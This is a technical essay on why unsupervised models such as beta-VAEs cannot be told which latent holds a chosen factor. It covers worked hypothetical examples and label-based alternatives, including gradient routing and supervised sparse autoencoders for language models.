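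The thresholds also hold approximately for some deep networks. Wang and Ziyin trained nonlinear beta-VAEs with five latents on the MNIST digits. The linear theory predicts that the five strongest components disappear at beta values of 2.57, 2.84, 3.25, 3.74 and 5.12. As beta passed these values, the generated digits became blurrier and less varied, and above 5.12 the model produced the same image every time. On dSprites, Burgess and colleagues found that the code captured position first, then scale, then shape and rotation.

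Nobody has proved that the sets are nested in deep networks, where the starting conditions can matter. *Don't Blame the ELBO!* reports results for deep VAEs with 200 latents that learned their decoder noise while training on MNIST. Between 17 and 74 per cent of the latents were passive after training, depending on the initial noise level. Such differences could produce sets that the linear model rules out, but they do not help a user obtain a particular set.

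The count also assumes that each factor has its own component. If older people in the photographs wear glasses more often, a principal component may combine glasses with signs of age, and then no value of beta separates them in a linear model.

Beta helps with exclusion, but for every factor at once. Suppose one latent in the linear model stores a component with 1.61 nats. Splitting that component evenly between two latents raises the loss by at least 0.80 nats times beta, so the best solution never stores a component twice. Because this applies to every component in the code, a user cannot use beta to separate glasses while leaving the other properties mixed.

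### No way to check without labels

Any statistic computed only from images and codes has the same value whether the user wants the model to separate glasses or hats. It therefore cannot show that the model has separated the property the user wanted, though it may show that the model has separated some property. In experiments by Locatello and colleagues, even the easier task of recognising a well-disentangled model seemed impossible without labels.

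In practice, people find the factors they want by looking at latent traversals. A user who sees glasses appear across a row of faces has identified the factor, and can then move that latent to position 1 without changing the loss. But this works only if the model has isolated glasses, and the user has in effect provided a label after training.

Training many models can improve the odds of isolating a chosen factor, such as glasses. If one run in 20 isolates glasses, 45 runs give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. If the code never contains glasses at the chosen beta, more runs do not help. The user can also search over beta and score each model only on how well it isolates glasses, but this only selects the best of the available sets of factors.

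### Glasses in latent 1 and nothing else

A user has a collection of face photographs and wants latent 1 to encode glasses, without isolating any other property. To apply the linear model, we assume the images are grey, have 64 by 64 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and differ in the five ways listed below. One face in ten has glasses, which cover 150 pixels and change each by 0.3. Glasses therefore add a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3², or 0.0081, to each of these pixels, for a total of about 1.2. The decoder's noise has variance 0.1. These figures and those below are all hypothetical.

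| Property | Pixels changed | Variance per pixel | Total variance | Lost when beta exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 2,000 | 0.04 | 80 | 800 |
| Head angle | 1,200 | 0.0225 | 27 | 270 |
| Lighting | 1,500 | 0.01 | 15 | 150 |
| Glasses | 150 | 0.0081 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Earrings | 20 | 0.0225 | 0.45 | 4.5 |

If the request for "nothing else isolated" means that the code should contain only glasses, no beta achieves this. With beta between 4.5 and 12, the code contains glasses, but also background, head angle and lighting. Above 12, the glasses disappear while the other three remain.

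The user may instead want the other properties to stay in the code, mixed together in latents 2 to 32. This also fails, because the four surviving properties have different variances, so each gets its own latent. The glasses are in only one latent, as the user wanted, but the chance that it is latent 1 is only 1 in 32.

The beta-VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained on CelebA, a dataset of more complicated, real photographs, gave a similar result. It found separate latents for skin colour and image saturation, which nobody had specified, but did not precisely isolate sunglasses. Higgins and colleagues note that a higher beta may remove factors that change only a few pixels.

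### A different beta for each latent

An obvious response is to give each latent its own beta. For a latent with weight β that stores a component of variance v, substituting the best noise level from Wang and Ziyin's solution into their loss gives a minimum of

β/2 + (β/2) ln(v / (βs))

Suppose two components have variances of 9 and 1, two latents have betas of 1 and 4, and s = 0.1. If the low-beta latent stores the stronger component, the two losses are 2.75 and 3.83, a total of 6.58. Swapping the components gives losses of 1.65 and 8.23, a total of 9.88. A stronger component takes more information to store, so the total loss is lower when it is stored in the latent with the lower beta. In general, the latent with the lowest beta stores the component with the highest variance, the latent with the next lowest beta stores the component with the next highest variance, and so on.

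Separate betas therefore remove the symmetry between latents, and a user who knows the variances can exploit this. In the face example, glasses rank fourth. The user could set beta to 11 for latent 1, to 1, 2 and 3 for latents 2, 3 and 4, and to 20 for the rest. In the linear model, the best solution then stores glasses in latent 1 and background, head angle and lighting in latents 2 to 4, and leaves the rest passive.

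The betas must also be far enough apart. A calculation in the same model shows that training can settle in a local optimum where two components occupy each other's latents, unless the ratio of the two betas exceeds the square root of the ratio of the components' variances. For lighting and glasses, that square root is about 3.5, so betas of 3 and 11 are just sufficient. With betas of 3 and 4, the outcome would depend on the starting weights.

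This places glasses in latent 1 only if the user already knows where glasses rank among the factors and roughly how much they vary. Estimating these requires images labeled for glasses. If the user is wrong and glasses rank fifth, latent 1 will hold something else, and the user cannot detect the error from the loss.

Separate betas do not improve selection. The strongest component goes with the lowest beta, the next strongest with the next lowest, and so on, so the ratio of variance to beta falls with each weaker component. Once the ratio drops below s, that component and every weaker one are lost. The possible sets of retained components are the same K + 1 as before, and the code still cannot include glasses without the three stronger properties.

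### Penalising only some of the latents

In the extreme case, the user penalises some latents and leaves the others free. If only latent 1 has a penalty, using it gives the model no advantage while a free latent is available, so the model encodes the glasses in a free latent instead. If latent 1 is the only free one, a linear model uses it for the strongest component, background brightness. A nonlinear encoder could store several properties in it, like the single latent for scale and position in the opening section, because the noise can shrink almost to zero without a penalty.

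InfoGAN uses a different method to treat some latents specially. It trains a generator to produce realistic images from random inputs, and rewards it when a second network can use the image to recover the inputs the user has chosen. In the comparison by Higgins and colleagues, a model trained on chairs had one continuous input chosen this way, which came to represent either the viewing angle or the width of the chair. Choosing the input in advance did not let the user choose which of the two properties it would represent.

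Higgins and colleagues also describe InfoGAN as sensitive to how many inputs are rewarded and to their prior distributions, both of which require some knowledge of the data to choose. Because InfoGAN is a different type of model, this comparison illustrates the point about beta-VAEs but does not test it.

In deriving the beta-VAE, Higgins and colleagues set aside a separate subset of latents for factors that depend on one another. But the loss applies the same beta to every latent and cannot assign any of them to that subset. The division also follows from the statistics of the factors, so a user could not use it to reserve a latent for glasses. The paper's disentanglement scores do not test this division because they come from dSprites, which has no dependent factors.

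The grouped penalty that Chen, Xiang and Wang tested affects how complex the isolated features tend to be, but the user again cannot choose which features it isolates.

### Changing the pixels, the data or the prior

If variance determines which properties survive, a user could try to raise the variance of the chosen one. One option is to give more weight to errors in the 150 pixels where glasses appear. But turning the head and changing the lighting also alter those pixels. Suppose they do so with the variances per pixel in the table, while the background does not affect that area. With a weight of 100, the totals become:

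| Property | Original variance | Variance with eye area weighted 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Head angle | 27 | 361 |
| Lighting | 15 | 164 |
| Glasses | 1.2 | 122 |
| Background brightness | 80 | 80 |

Weighting a region of the image favours every factor that affects that region. Glasses then take priority over the background, but never over head angle or lighting, because both vary more than glasses within the weighted area. The weights may also make the effects of different factors overlap more, so that the factors no longer separate cleanly.

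A loss can target a chosen factor, but only if it contains information about that factor. For example, Michlo and colleagues restored disentanglement on their dataset with a new reconstruction loss that depended on the distance between two positions, and position was the factor they wanted to recover.

Editing the data works better. Adding photographs until half of the faces have glasses raises the variance of glasses from 1.2 to 3.4, the maximum achievable by changing frequency alone, but glasses still rank fourth. A stricter approach keeps only photographs with the same background, head angle and lighting. Glasses then have the highest variance of the remaining properties, and any beta between 4.5 and 12 keeps them and removes the earrings. If the model has only one latent, that latent must encode the glasses.

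In the linear model, this fully satisfies the original request. But someone had to sort the photographs by three other properties, and unsupervised training was meant to make such knowledge unnecessary. By editing a beta-VAE's training images, Zietlow and colleagues also changed which code it learned, but their edits favoured the code of a model they had already trained and picked by its MIG, a score that requires the true factor values.

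A third possibility is to change the prior. Wei and Sun give each latent its own prior, a mixture of several Gaussians, and prove that reordering the latents changes the loss if no two priors are the same. If 10 per cent of the faces in a dataset have glasses, a user could give latent 1 a prior with two narrow peaks, containing 90 and 10 per cent of the probability.

This makes the penalty, beta times the KL, lower for storing glasses in latent 1 than in a latent with the standard Gaussian prior. In latent 1, a face without glasses has a KL of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, and a face with them has a KL of −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, for an average of 0.33. With the Gaussian prior, keeping the two groups six noise standard deviations apart requires an average of at least 0.72 nats. But if hats also appear on one face in ten, storing hats in latent 1 reduces the KL by exactly the same amount, and hats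 change more pixels.

The shape of the prior is even less specific for continuous properties, because a flexible encoder can stretch almost any continuous distribution into almost any other, and the decoder can undo the stretching. Wei and Sun point out that a model may not recover the sources even if its priors are flexible enough to match each one.

In their own model, the priors are learned along with the networks. Swapping two latents together with their priors then leaves the loss unchanged, so the starting values again determine which latent holds which source. To make latent 1 encode glasses, the user has to set its prior by hand, which requires knowing how common glasses are in the photographs and that no other property is equally common.

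## What does tie a latent to a chosen factor

Neither the images nor the KL penalty singles out glasses, so a user who wants latent 1 to encode them has to specify this somehow. The user can search trained models for a latent that encodes glasses, or use labels or groupings of images during training to change what the networks learn. Searching takes less information, but it works only if a model has already isolated glasses in a latent.

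### Naming latents after training

The simplest search needs one trained beta-VAE. The user averages each latent's KL over the images and discards the passive latents, whose average is close to zero. Duan and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, use a cutoff of 0.01 nats. The user then traverses each remaining latent, starting from several different faces, to see whether any of them adds glasses and changes nothing else.

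A few labels make the search less subjective. Suppose the user marks 100 photographs, 10 of which show glasses, and compares each latent's average in the two groups. For a latent unrelated to glasses, the difference has a standard error of about a third of the latent's standard deviation. Among 31 such latents, the largest chance difference will be about 0.8 standard deviations. A latent that stores only glasses, with the two groups six noise standard deviations apart, differs by about 2.9 of its own standard deviations and stands out clearly. A latent in which glasses account for a small share of the variation may not.

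The search fails if the model dropped glasses from its code, because no latent differs between the groups. If the model split the factor, as the 2017 beta-VAE split rotation over two latents, the user has to work out how to move both together. If one latent mixes two factors, as the CelebA latent for age and gender did, naming it after one of them is misleading. Renaming latents fixes none of these problems, so the user has to train more models and choose among them.

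Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking makes that choice without labels, by favouring models whose latents match those of copies trained from other seeds. For each pair of models, Duan and colleagues build a table R of the strength of the link between every latent in one model and every latent in the other, ignoring signs. Each informative latent then scores

r² / Σ R

where r is the largest entry in the latent's row or column and the sum runs over that row or column. They average these scores over both models' informative latents, and a model's final score is its median over all its partners.

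Suppose two models each use two latents for position. If both models store horizontal and vertical position separately, every row contains a 1 and a 0, and the score is 1. If one model's code is rotated by 45 degrees, all four entries are 0.71, and the score falls to 0.5 / 1.41, or 0.35.

On dSprites and 3D Shapes, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four scores that use labels, or 0.60 when the comparisons also paired models with different penalty strengths. The correlation among the labelled scores themselves was only slightly higher, at 0.67. But the method cannot identify a single good model among bad ones, because no other model matches it. It also often gives higher ranks to models that leave out some factors, since these tend to separate the rest more cleanly.

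Duan and colleagues' ranking assumes no single correct set of factors, which they count as an advantage. A code may describe colour by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and either can rank highly. This is a drawback for a user who needs a latent for hue, because the top-ranked model may have a latent for red instead.

A small number of labels removes that ambiguity. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained 23,040 models on four datasets, in groups of 36 that covered six penalty strengths with six seeds per strength. They used scores on 100 or 1,000 labelled images to choose models, then checked the choices against scores on 10,000 other labelled images. With 100 labels, 0.01 per cent of dSprites, they could identify good models using MIG or DCI Disentanglement. The SAP score was less reliable with so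 few labels because it requires training a classifier for every factor, and one factor in Cars3D has 183 values.

Selection still worked when Locatello and colleagues made the labels worse by reducing each factor to at most five values, replacing 10 per cent of the labels with random ones, or labelling only two factors. The last change did the most harm, so they recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

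### Removing the strongest factors

Estermann and colleagues found a way to reach weaker factors without labels. They trained a population of VAEs and repeatedly replaced those that scored poorly on Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking with altered copies of those that scored better. The best models consistently isolated the factors that change the pixels most, then stopped learning new ones. In one example, the ranking score was 0.90, but the MIG was only 0.20 because most factors were missing.

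They turned this failure into a procedure:

1. Train until the ranking score stops improving, then encode all the images with the best model.
2. For each active latent, find a range of images over which its value hardly changes. Keep only the images that lie in such a range for every active latent.
3. Train again on the reduced dataset. The strongest factors now barely vary, so the model has to learn weaker ones.
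4. Repeat until the data run out or the models find nothing consistent. Use the latents from all rounds as substitute labels to train one final model.

On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the final models had higher average MIG and DCI Disentanglement scores than the earlier unsupervised methods, and their scores were close to those of a version trained with all the true labels.

For the hypothetical faces of the previous section, this procedure would automate the user's sorting of photographs. It would learn background, head angle and lighting, then hold them nearly constant, which would leave glasses with the highest remaining variance. The user still does not choose the order in which factors are learned, and has to recognise glasses when they appear. Each round also leaves less data. In dSprites, fixing both positions and the scale at one value each would leave 120 of the 737,280 images. Estermann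 and colleagues keep ranges of values, which leaves more, but a collection of photographs already lacks many combinations of factors.

### Labels and groupings during training

In the few-label study, Locatello and colleagues also added a term to the objective that penalises latents when they fail to predict the factors assigned to them. The term is calculated only on the labelled images. With as few as 100 of these, this gave better disentanglement than using the labels only to choose a model.

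A loss term that uses labels to train latent 1 to predict glasses breaks the symmetry between latents, which no value of beta can do. Suppose the prediction from latent 1 gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. Its cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a yes-or-no prediction, is then about 0.05 nats per labelled face. If we swap latent 1 with a latent unrelated to glasses, the best available prediction is the base rate of 10 per cent for every face, and the cross-entropy rises to 0.33 nats. The swap doesn't change the reconstruction and KL terms, so only the labels determine which latent encodes glasses.

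A semi-supervised VAE goes further and makes the label part of the code. The decoder receives the labelled property along with the ordinary latents, and the encoder learns to infer the property when an image has no label. Locatello and colleagues note that such methods separate only some observed factors from the other latents, which stay entangled with one another. This is close to the earlier request for glasses in one latent and everything else mixed together in the rest.

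The KL penalty now helps keep the chosen factor out of the other latents. The decoder already receives a yes-or-no label for glasses, so storing that label again in another latent would add to the penalty without improving the image. But the label doesn't describe the shape or tint of the frames. Storing those details in the other latents still improves the reconstruction, so training can favor it, and changing those latents could still alter the glasses.

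Grouping images by the factor that varies can replace explicit values for that factor. DC-IGN, a 2015 model with a latent for lighting, was trained on batches sorted this way. For a batch showing one face under changing light, Kulkarni and colleagues let the lighting latent vary and replaced every other latent with its average over the batch before decoding. The decoder could then reproduce the differences between the images only through the lighting latent. During the backward pass, they also pushed the other latents towards their averages, which trained the encoder to keep those latents constant when the lighting changed.

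This requires control over how the images are made, or a large enough collection to find near-matches. Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden (2019), in *Gated Variational Autoencoders*, need only pairs of images that share a property. They divide the code into partitions and train the network to turn one image of a pair into the other. To train the partition for size in dSprites, they might give the encoder a small heart on the left and compare the output with a small square on the right. Size is the only property of the second image that can be predicted from the first, so encoding anything else would not help.

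The decoder uses the whole code in the forward pass, and the KL term covers all of it. But gradients, which determine how each weight changes, flow back only through the partition assigned to that pair. Other pairs, which share position or shape, train other partitions. Because the target differs from the input, the best output during this training is a blurred average. Vowels and colleagues therefore suggest freezing the encoder afterwards and training the decoder to reconstruct images in the usual way.

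Adding this gating to three kinds of VAE, including the beta-VAE, improved the average disentanglement scores. On photographs of faces, it separated head pose from expression even when the groupings were noisy. The method controls which partition holds a factor, but not how the partition encodes it. When the pairs shared both horizontal and vertical position, a single partition had to hold both, and the pairing did nothing to separate them within it.

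### An identifiable VAE

The methods above rely on experiments. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that an extra observed variable u can make the latents recoverable from data. It might be a class label, the time at which someone took a photograph, or the previous frame of a video. The prior, fixed in a beta-VAE, now depends on u:

p(z|u) = Π_i p(z_i|u)

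The latents must be independent for each value of u, but they may be dependent over the dataset as a whole. Each p(z_i|u) must belong to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian, and the decoder must turn different codes into different images. If the model then fits the data perfectly, its latents z are related to the true ones z* by

(T*_1(z*_1), …, T*_n(z*_n)) = A (T_1(z_1), …, T_n(z_n))

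in the simplest case. The T functions each act on one latent, and A is an invertible matrix that may still mix them. Khemakhem and colleagues show that A often reduces to a reordering, provided that u changes more than the latents' means.

An example with two latents shows why a difference in means is not enough. In one group of images, both latents have variance 1. In the other, the first has variance 4 and the second has variance 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves the latents independent in the first group but gives them a correlation of 0.6 in the second. A model that requires independent latents within each group therefore cannot use the rotated code. If the groups had differed only in their means, the rotated latents would have been independent in both, and no amount of data could have revealed the rotation.

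The variable u must also take enough different values. The formal theorem requires at least nk + 1, where n is the number of latents and k is the number of quantities that describe how each latent's distribution changes. Ten Gaussian latents whose means and variances both depend on u therefore require at least 21 values, and the changes must not all be of the same kind. A label that only records whether a face has glasses has two values, which is too few for this example.

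The theorem guarantees recovery of all the true latents, up to their order and a rescaling of each. It does not target a chosen factor, so a user still has to find out which latent encodes glasses. The variable u need not be the factor of interest. For example, the time of day could help to identify a latent for lighting without anyone labelling the light.

### Splitting a code between two groups of digits

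An experiment with handwritten digits shows the separate roles of a penalty and labels. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on MNIST with a code of 32 numbers. They wanted the top 16 to describe the digits 0 to 4 and the bottom 16 to describe the digits 5 to 9. The model is not a VAE, because its code has no noise and its loss has no KL term. But its penalty, like a KL term, discourages the encoder from storing anything that does not improve the reconstruction.

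Each image passes through the encoder to the full code, and one decoder rebuilds the image from all 32 numbers. The labels matter only in the backward pass. For a digit from 0 to 4, the reconstruction error sends gradients back through the top half alone, and for a digit from 5 to 9, through the bottom half alone. If m is a list of ones for the chosen half and zeros for the other, the decoder receives

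m × z + (1 − m) × stop(z)

where stop leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The expression always equals z, so masking changes what the encoder learns without changing what the decoder sees.

The loss is the average absolute error per pixel plus two penalties: an L1 penalty, equal to 0.003 times the sum of the absolute values of the code, and a penalty with weight 0.1 that discourages correlation between the code's two halves. The masks apply only to the reconstruction error, so the L1 penalty acts on the whole code for every image. When the input is a 3, the reconstruction error trains the top half to describe the digit, while the L1 penalty shrinks it. The bottom half isn't rewarded for describing the 3, so the L1 penalty pushes it close to zero, acting as strongly on small values as on large ones.

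To test what each half contains, Cloud and colleagues trained two more decoders, which they call certificates. Each is trained to reconstruct all ten digits from one half of the code, without affecting the encoder. If a certificate fails on a digit that the main decoder reconstructs well, the information must be in the other half. This is a stricter test than a traversal because a certificate can use any information that a three-layer network can learn to extract.

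The bottom half's certificate had an average error of 0.08 on the digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on the digits 0 to 4, for which it drew nearly the same blur every time. The top half showed the reverse pattern. Results hardly varied across 20 runs, whereas the seed has a large effect on unsupervised models.

The same test on other versions of the training shows which ingredients matter:

| Training | Bottom half: error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
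|---|---|---|
| Masks and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Masks, L1 penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Masks, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Masks, no penalties, a separate decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No masks, both penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No masks, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| No masks, L1 penalty, trained on 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| No masks, no penalties, trained on 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |

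Without masks, the penalties do not split the code. They raise the error on both groups to 0.13, because every image trains both halves to store information. Swapping the halves would not change this loss, just as reordering the latents does not change a beta-VAE's loss, so nothing assigns a group of digits to either half.

Masks without penalties also fail to produce a split. When each group had its own main decoder, the bottom half learned only from the digits 5 to 9, yet its certificate reconstructed the digits 0 to 4 almost as well. Evidently the strokes that make up a 7 or a 9 can also describe a 1 or a 4. The last row shows this more simply, since an autoencoder that has never seen a digit below 5 can encode those digits with no loss of quality. With a shared decoder and no penalties, the certificate failed on both groups, so there was no split there either.

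The most informative setting uses an L1 penalty, no masks, and only training images of 5 to 9. Its errors of 0.27 and 0.11 are close to those of the masked model without the correlation penalty, so the masks are not essential. But this setting still requires labels to remove half the digits from the training data. The labels determine which information improves the reconstruction, and the penalty removes the rest. A beta-VAE has a penalty but uses no labels.

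In another variant, Cloud and colleagues restricted gradients only for the digits 5 to 9 and let the other digits train the whole code. They had to raise the L1 penalty on the bottom half to 0.02, and the split was weaker, with errors of 0.23 and 0.13. Incomplete labelling can therefore be enough to produce a split, but it needs a stronger penalty, which also makes the wanted digits less accurate.

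The result depends on the setup. A wide range of settings gave a measurable difference between the two groups, but the difference was less obvious in the pictures outside the chosen settings. Cloud and colleagues call separating the digits "unnatural" for an autoencoder, which is why it takes heavy regularisation. They got similar results for most other ways of dividing the digits, and also split the code into ten parts, one for each digit.

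The masks target a group of images rather than a property that varies within every image. The top half of the latent code has to describe the whole of a 3, including its slant and thickness, and the bottom half has to do the same for a 7, so both halves encode slant. If we applied these masks to faces and sent every photograph with glasses to latent 1, that latent would also have to encode the head, the light and the background. To isolate glasses, we would need to compare images that share them, as Vowels and colleagues do with pairs, or train the latent to predict an explicit label.

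### Sparse autoencoders for language models

Researchers who study language models face a similar choice between discovering features and specifying them. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h inside a trained language model, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and rewrites them with a much larger set of latents, of which only a few are active at a time. The usual loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sparsity penalty)

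where ĥ is the reconstruction. Some versions, called TopK, instead keep a fixed number of the largest latents and set the rest to zero. As in a beta-VAE, the loss mentions no concept, and reordering the latents leaves it unchanged. People name each latent, or feature, afterwards by looking at the text that activates it.

Separate training runs on the same data find only some of the same features, so a researcher cannot name the features once and expect to find them all in later runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed and paired the features of two of them as well as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the features pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. On Pythia, a language model with 160 million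 parameters, 42 per cent of 32,768 features were shared. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with an autoencoder of about 131,000 features, 30 per cent were shared.

The share of features found in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more copies were trained. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in no other. Many of these had clear meanings, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who wanted that feature could train a second autoencoder on the same data and not find it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more between seeds than TopK versions. Longer training increased the agreement, while adding features reduced it.

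Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the older language model GPT-2 and estimated that a feature had, on average, about a 0.75 probability of reappearing in another run. Many features returned in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few lay between. This figure is not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues used a different language model and different autoencoders, and matched features by the decoder alone. Both studies also use a generous matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, which allows matched features to point 45 degrees apart.

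The unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of words and word fragments, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and more often responded to spelling or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, however, the unstable features of different runs covered nearly the same region of the activation space, even though individual features did not match, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that each run produces different axes within a shared space. The rotated codes of a VAE have the same ambiguity, and a sparsity penalty evidently does not always resolve it.

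They also pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates, and started a new autoencoder from the features most likely to reappear. The new autoencoder was more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well. Like Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, this method favours features that recur across training runs, and a user cannot request a feature for a particular concept.

### Features fixed in advance by labels

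Several recent methods let users assign a chosen concept to a latent. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) reserve the first few latents of a sparse autoencoder for labelled concepts. They add a cross-entropy term that trains each reserved latent to be close to 1 when its concept is present and 0 when it is absent. They tested this on Llama 3 8B with 26 concepts: toxic language, Shakespearean style, and 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers. For every concept, the reserved latent was the most informative one.

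The labels therefore put each concept in its reserved latent every time, but they did not clear it out of the other 24,000 or so latents. On average, the best single latent detected its concept with an accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.70 in an ordinary sparse autoencoder (chance is 0.5). The reported scores imply that, with the reserved latent removed, the next best one still reached about 0.72.

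In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) address that leakage. They first train a sparse autoencoder without labels, then continue training with a reserved slot for each concept and 10,000 free features. One added loss term ties each concept to its slot, another penalises correlation between the slots and the free features, and a third trains the slots to predict the answer to a question. They tested the method on GPT-2 with invented biographies and six relations, such as birth city and employer. To test whether a slot controls the model, they strengthened a slot other than the one a question called for and checked whether the answer changed accordingly.

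| Training | Concept activates its own slot (new phrasings) | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91% | 85% |
| Without the labels that tie concepts to slots | 17% | 5% |
| Without the penalty on correlation | 69% | 5% |

Removing the labels reduces placement to 17 per cent, which is chance with six slots. Removing the correlation penalty preserves most of the placement but destroys control, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the concept leaking into the free features. The digits experiment needed both labels and a penalty for much the same reason.

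Yang and colleagues compare their method, which relies on labels, with the beta-VAE, which relies on statistical independence. They point out that independence is a poor guide for facts about people, since a person's employer and city of work are correlated. Their ordinary sparse autoencoder had a MIG of 0.000 for all six relations, which means that no single feature stood out from the next most informative one, though the relations could still have been present. The evidence is limited to a small, old language model and text built from templates.

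*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) applies a related idea to images. It fixes the list of concepts before training, trains only a decoder for them, and uses the result to edit one concept at a time in prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### What labels cost

Labels have to cover the chosen factor, which takes many labels when the factor is rare. Among 100 randomly chosen photographs, a property found on one face in a hundred will appear about once, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it will not appear at all. A user who knows what to look for can search for examples, but has to repeat the search for each property. Härle and colleagues acknowledge that labelled data may be scarce and that supervising many concepts quickly becomes impractical. A sparse autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, and the methods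 above fixed between 6 and 26 of them.

Labelling errors also matter more for rare factors. If a coin toss replaces 10 per cent of the labels for glasses, 5 per cent of all the glasses labels will be wrong. In 100 photographs, 10 of them showing glasses, an average of about 4.5 faces without glasses will be labelled as having them, and 0.5 faces with glasses will be labelled as having none. Nearly a third of the 14 positive labels will then be wrong. The few-label study found that such noise did little harm, but in its datasets each factor's values are equally common.

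Random labelling errors tend to cancel out as the number of labels grows, but consistent errors do not, because the latent learns to predict the label rather than the property. If annotators mark only dark glasses, latent 1 will encode dark glasses, and clear glasses may be encoded elsewhere. Correlated properties cause a similar problem. If everyone with glasses in the labelled set is old, a latent for grey hair fits the labels equally well, and only photographs that break the pattern can distinguish the two.

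Labels also don't help with a factor that nobody thought to name. *Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, a task where unsupervised training has the advantage. Most of the labelled methods keep some capacity for this. The semi-supervised VAE has unlabelled latents, and AlignSAE has 10,000 free features. Anyone who later wants a seventh relation has to search those features by hand, or label examples of it and retrain.
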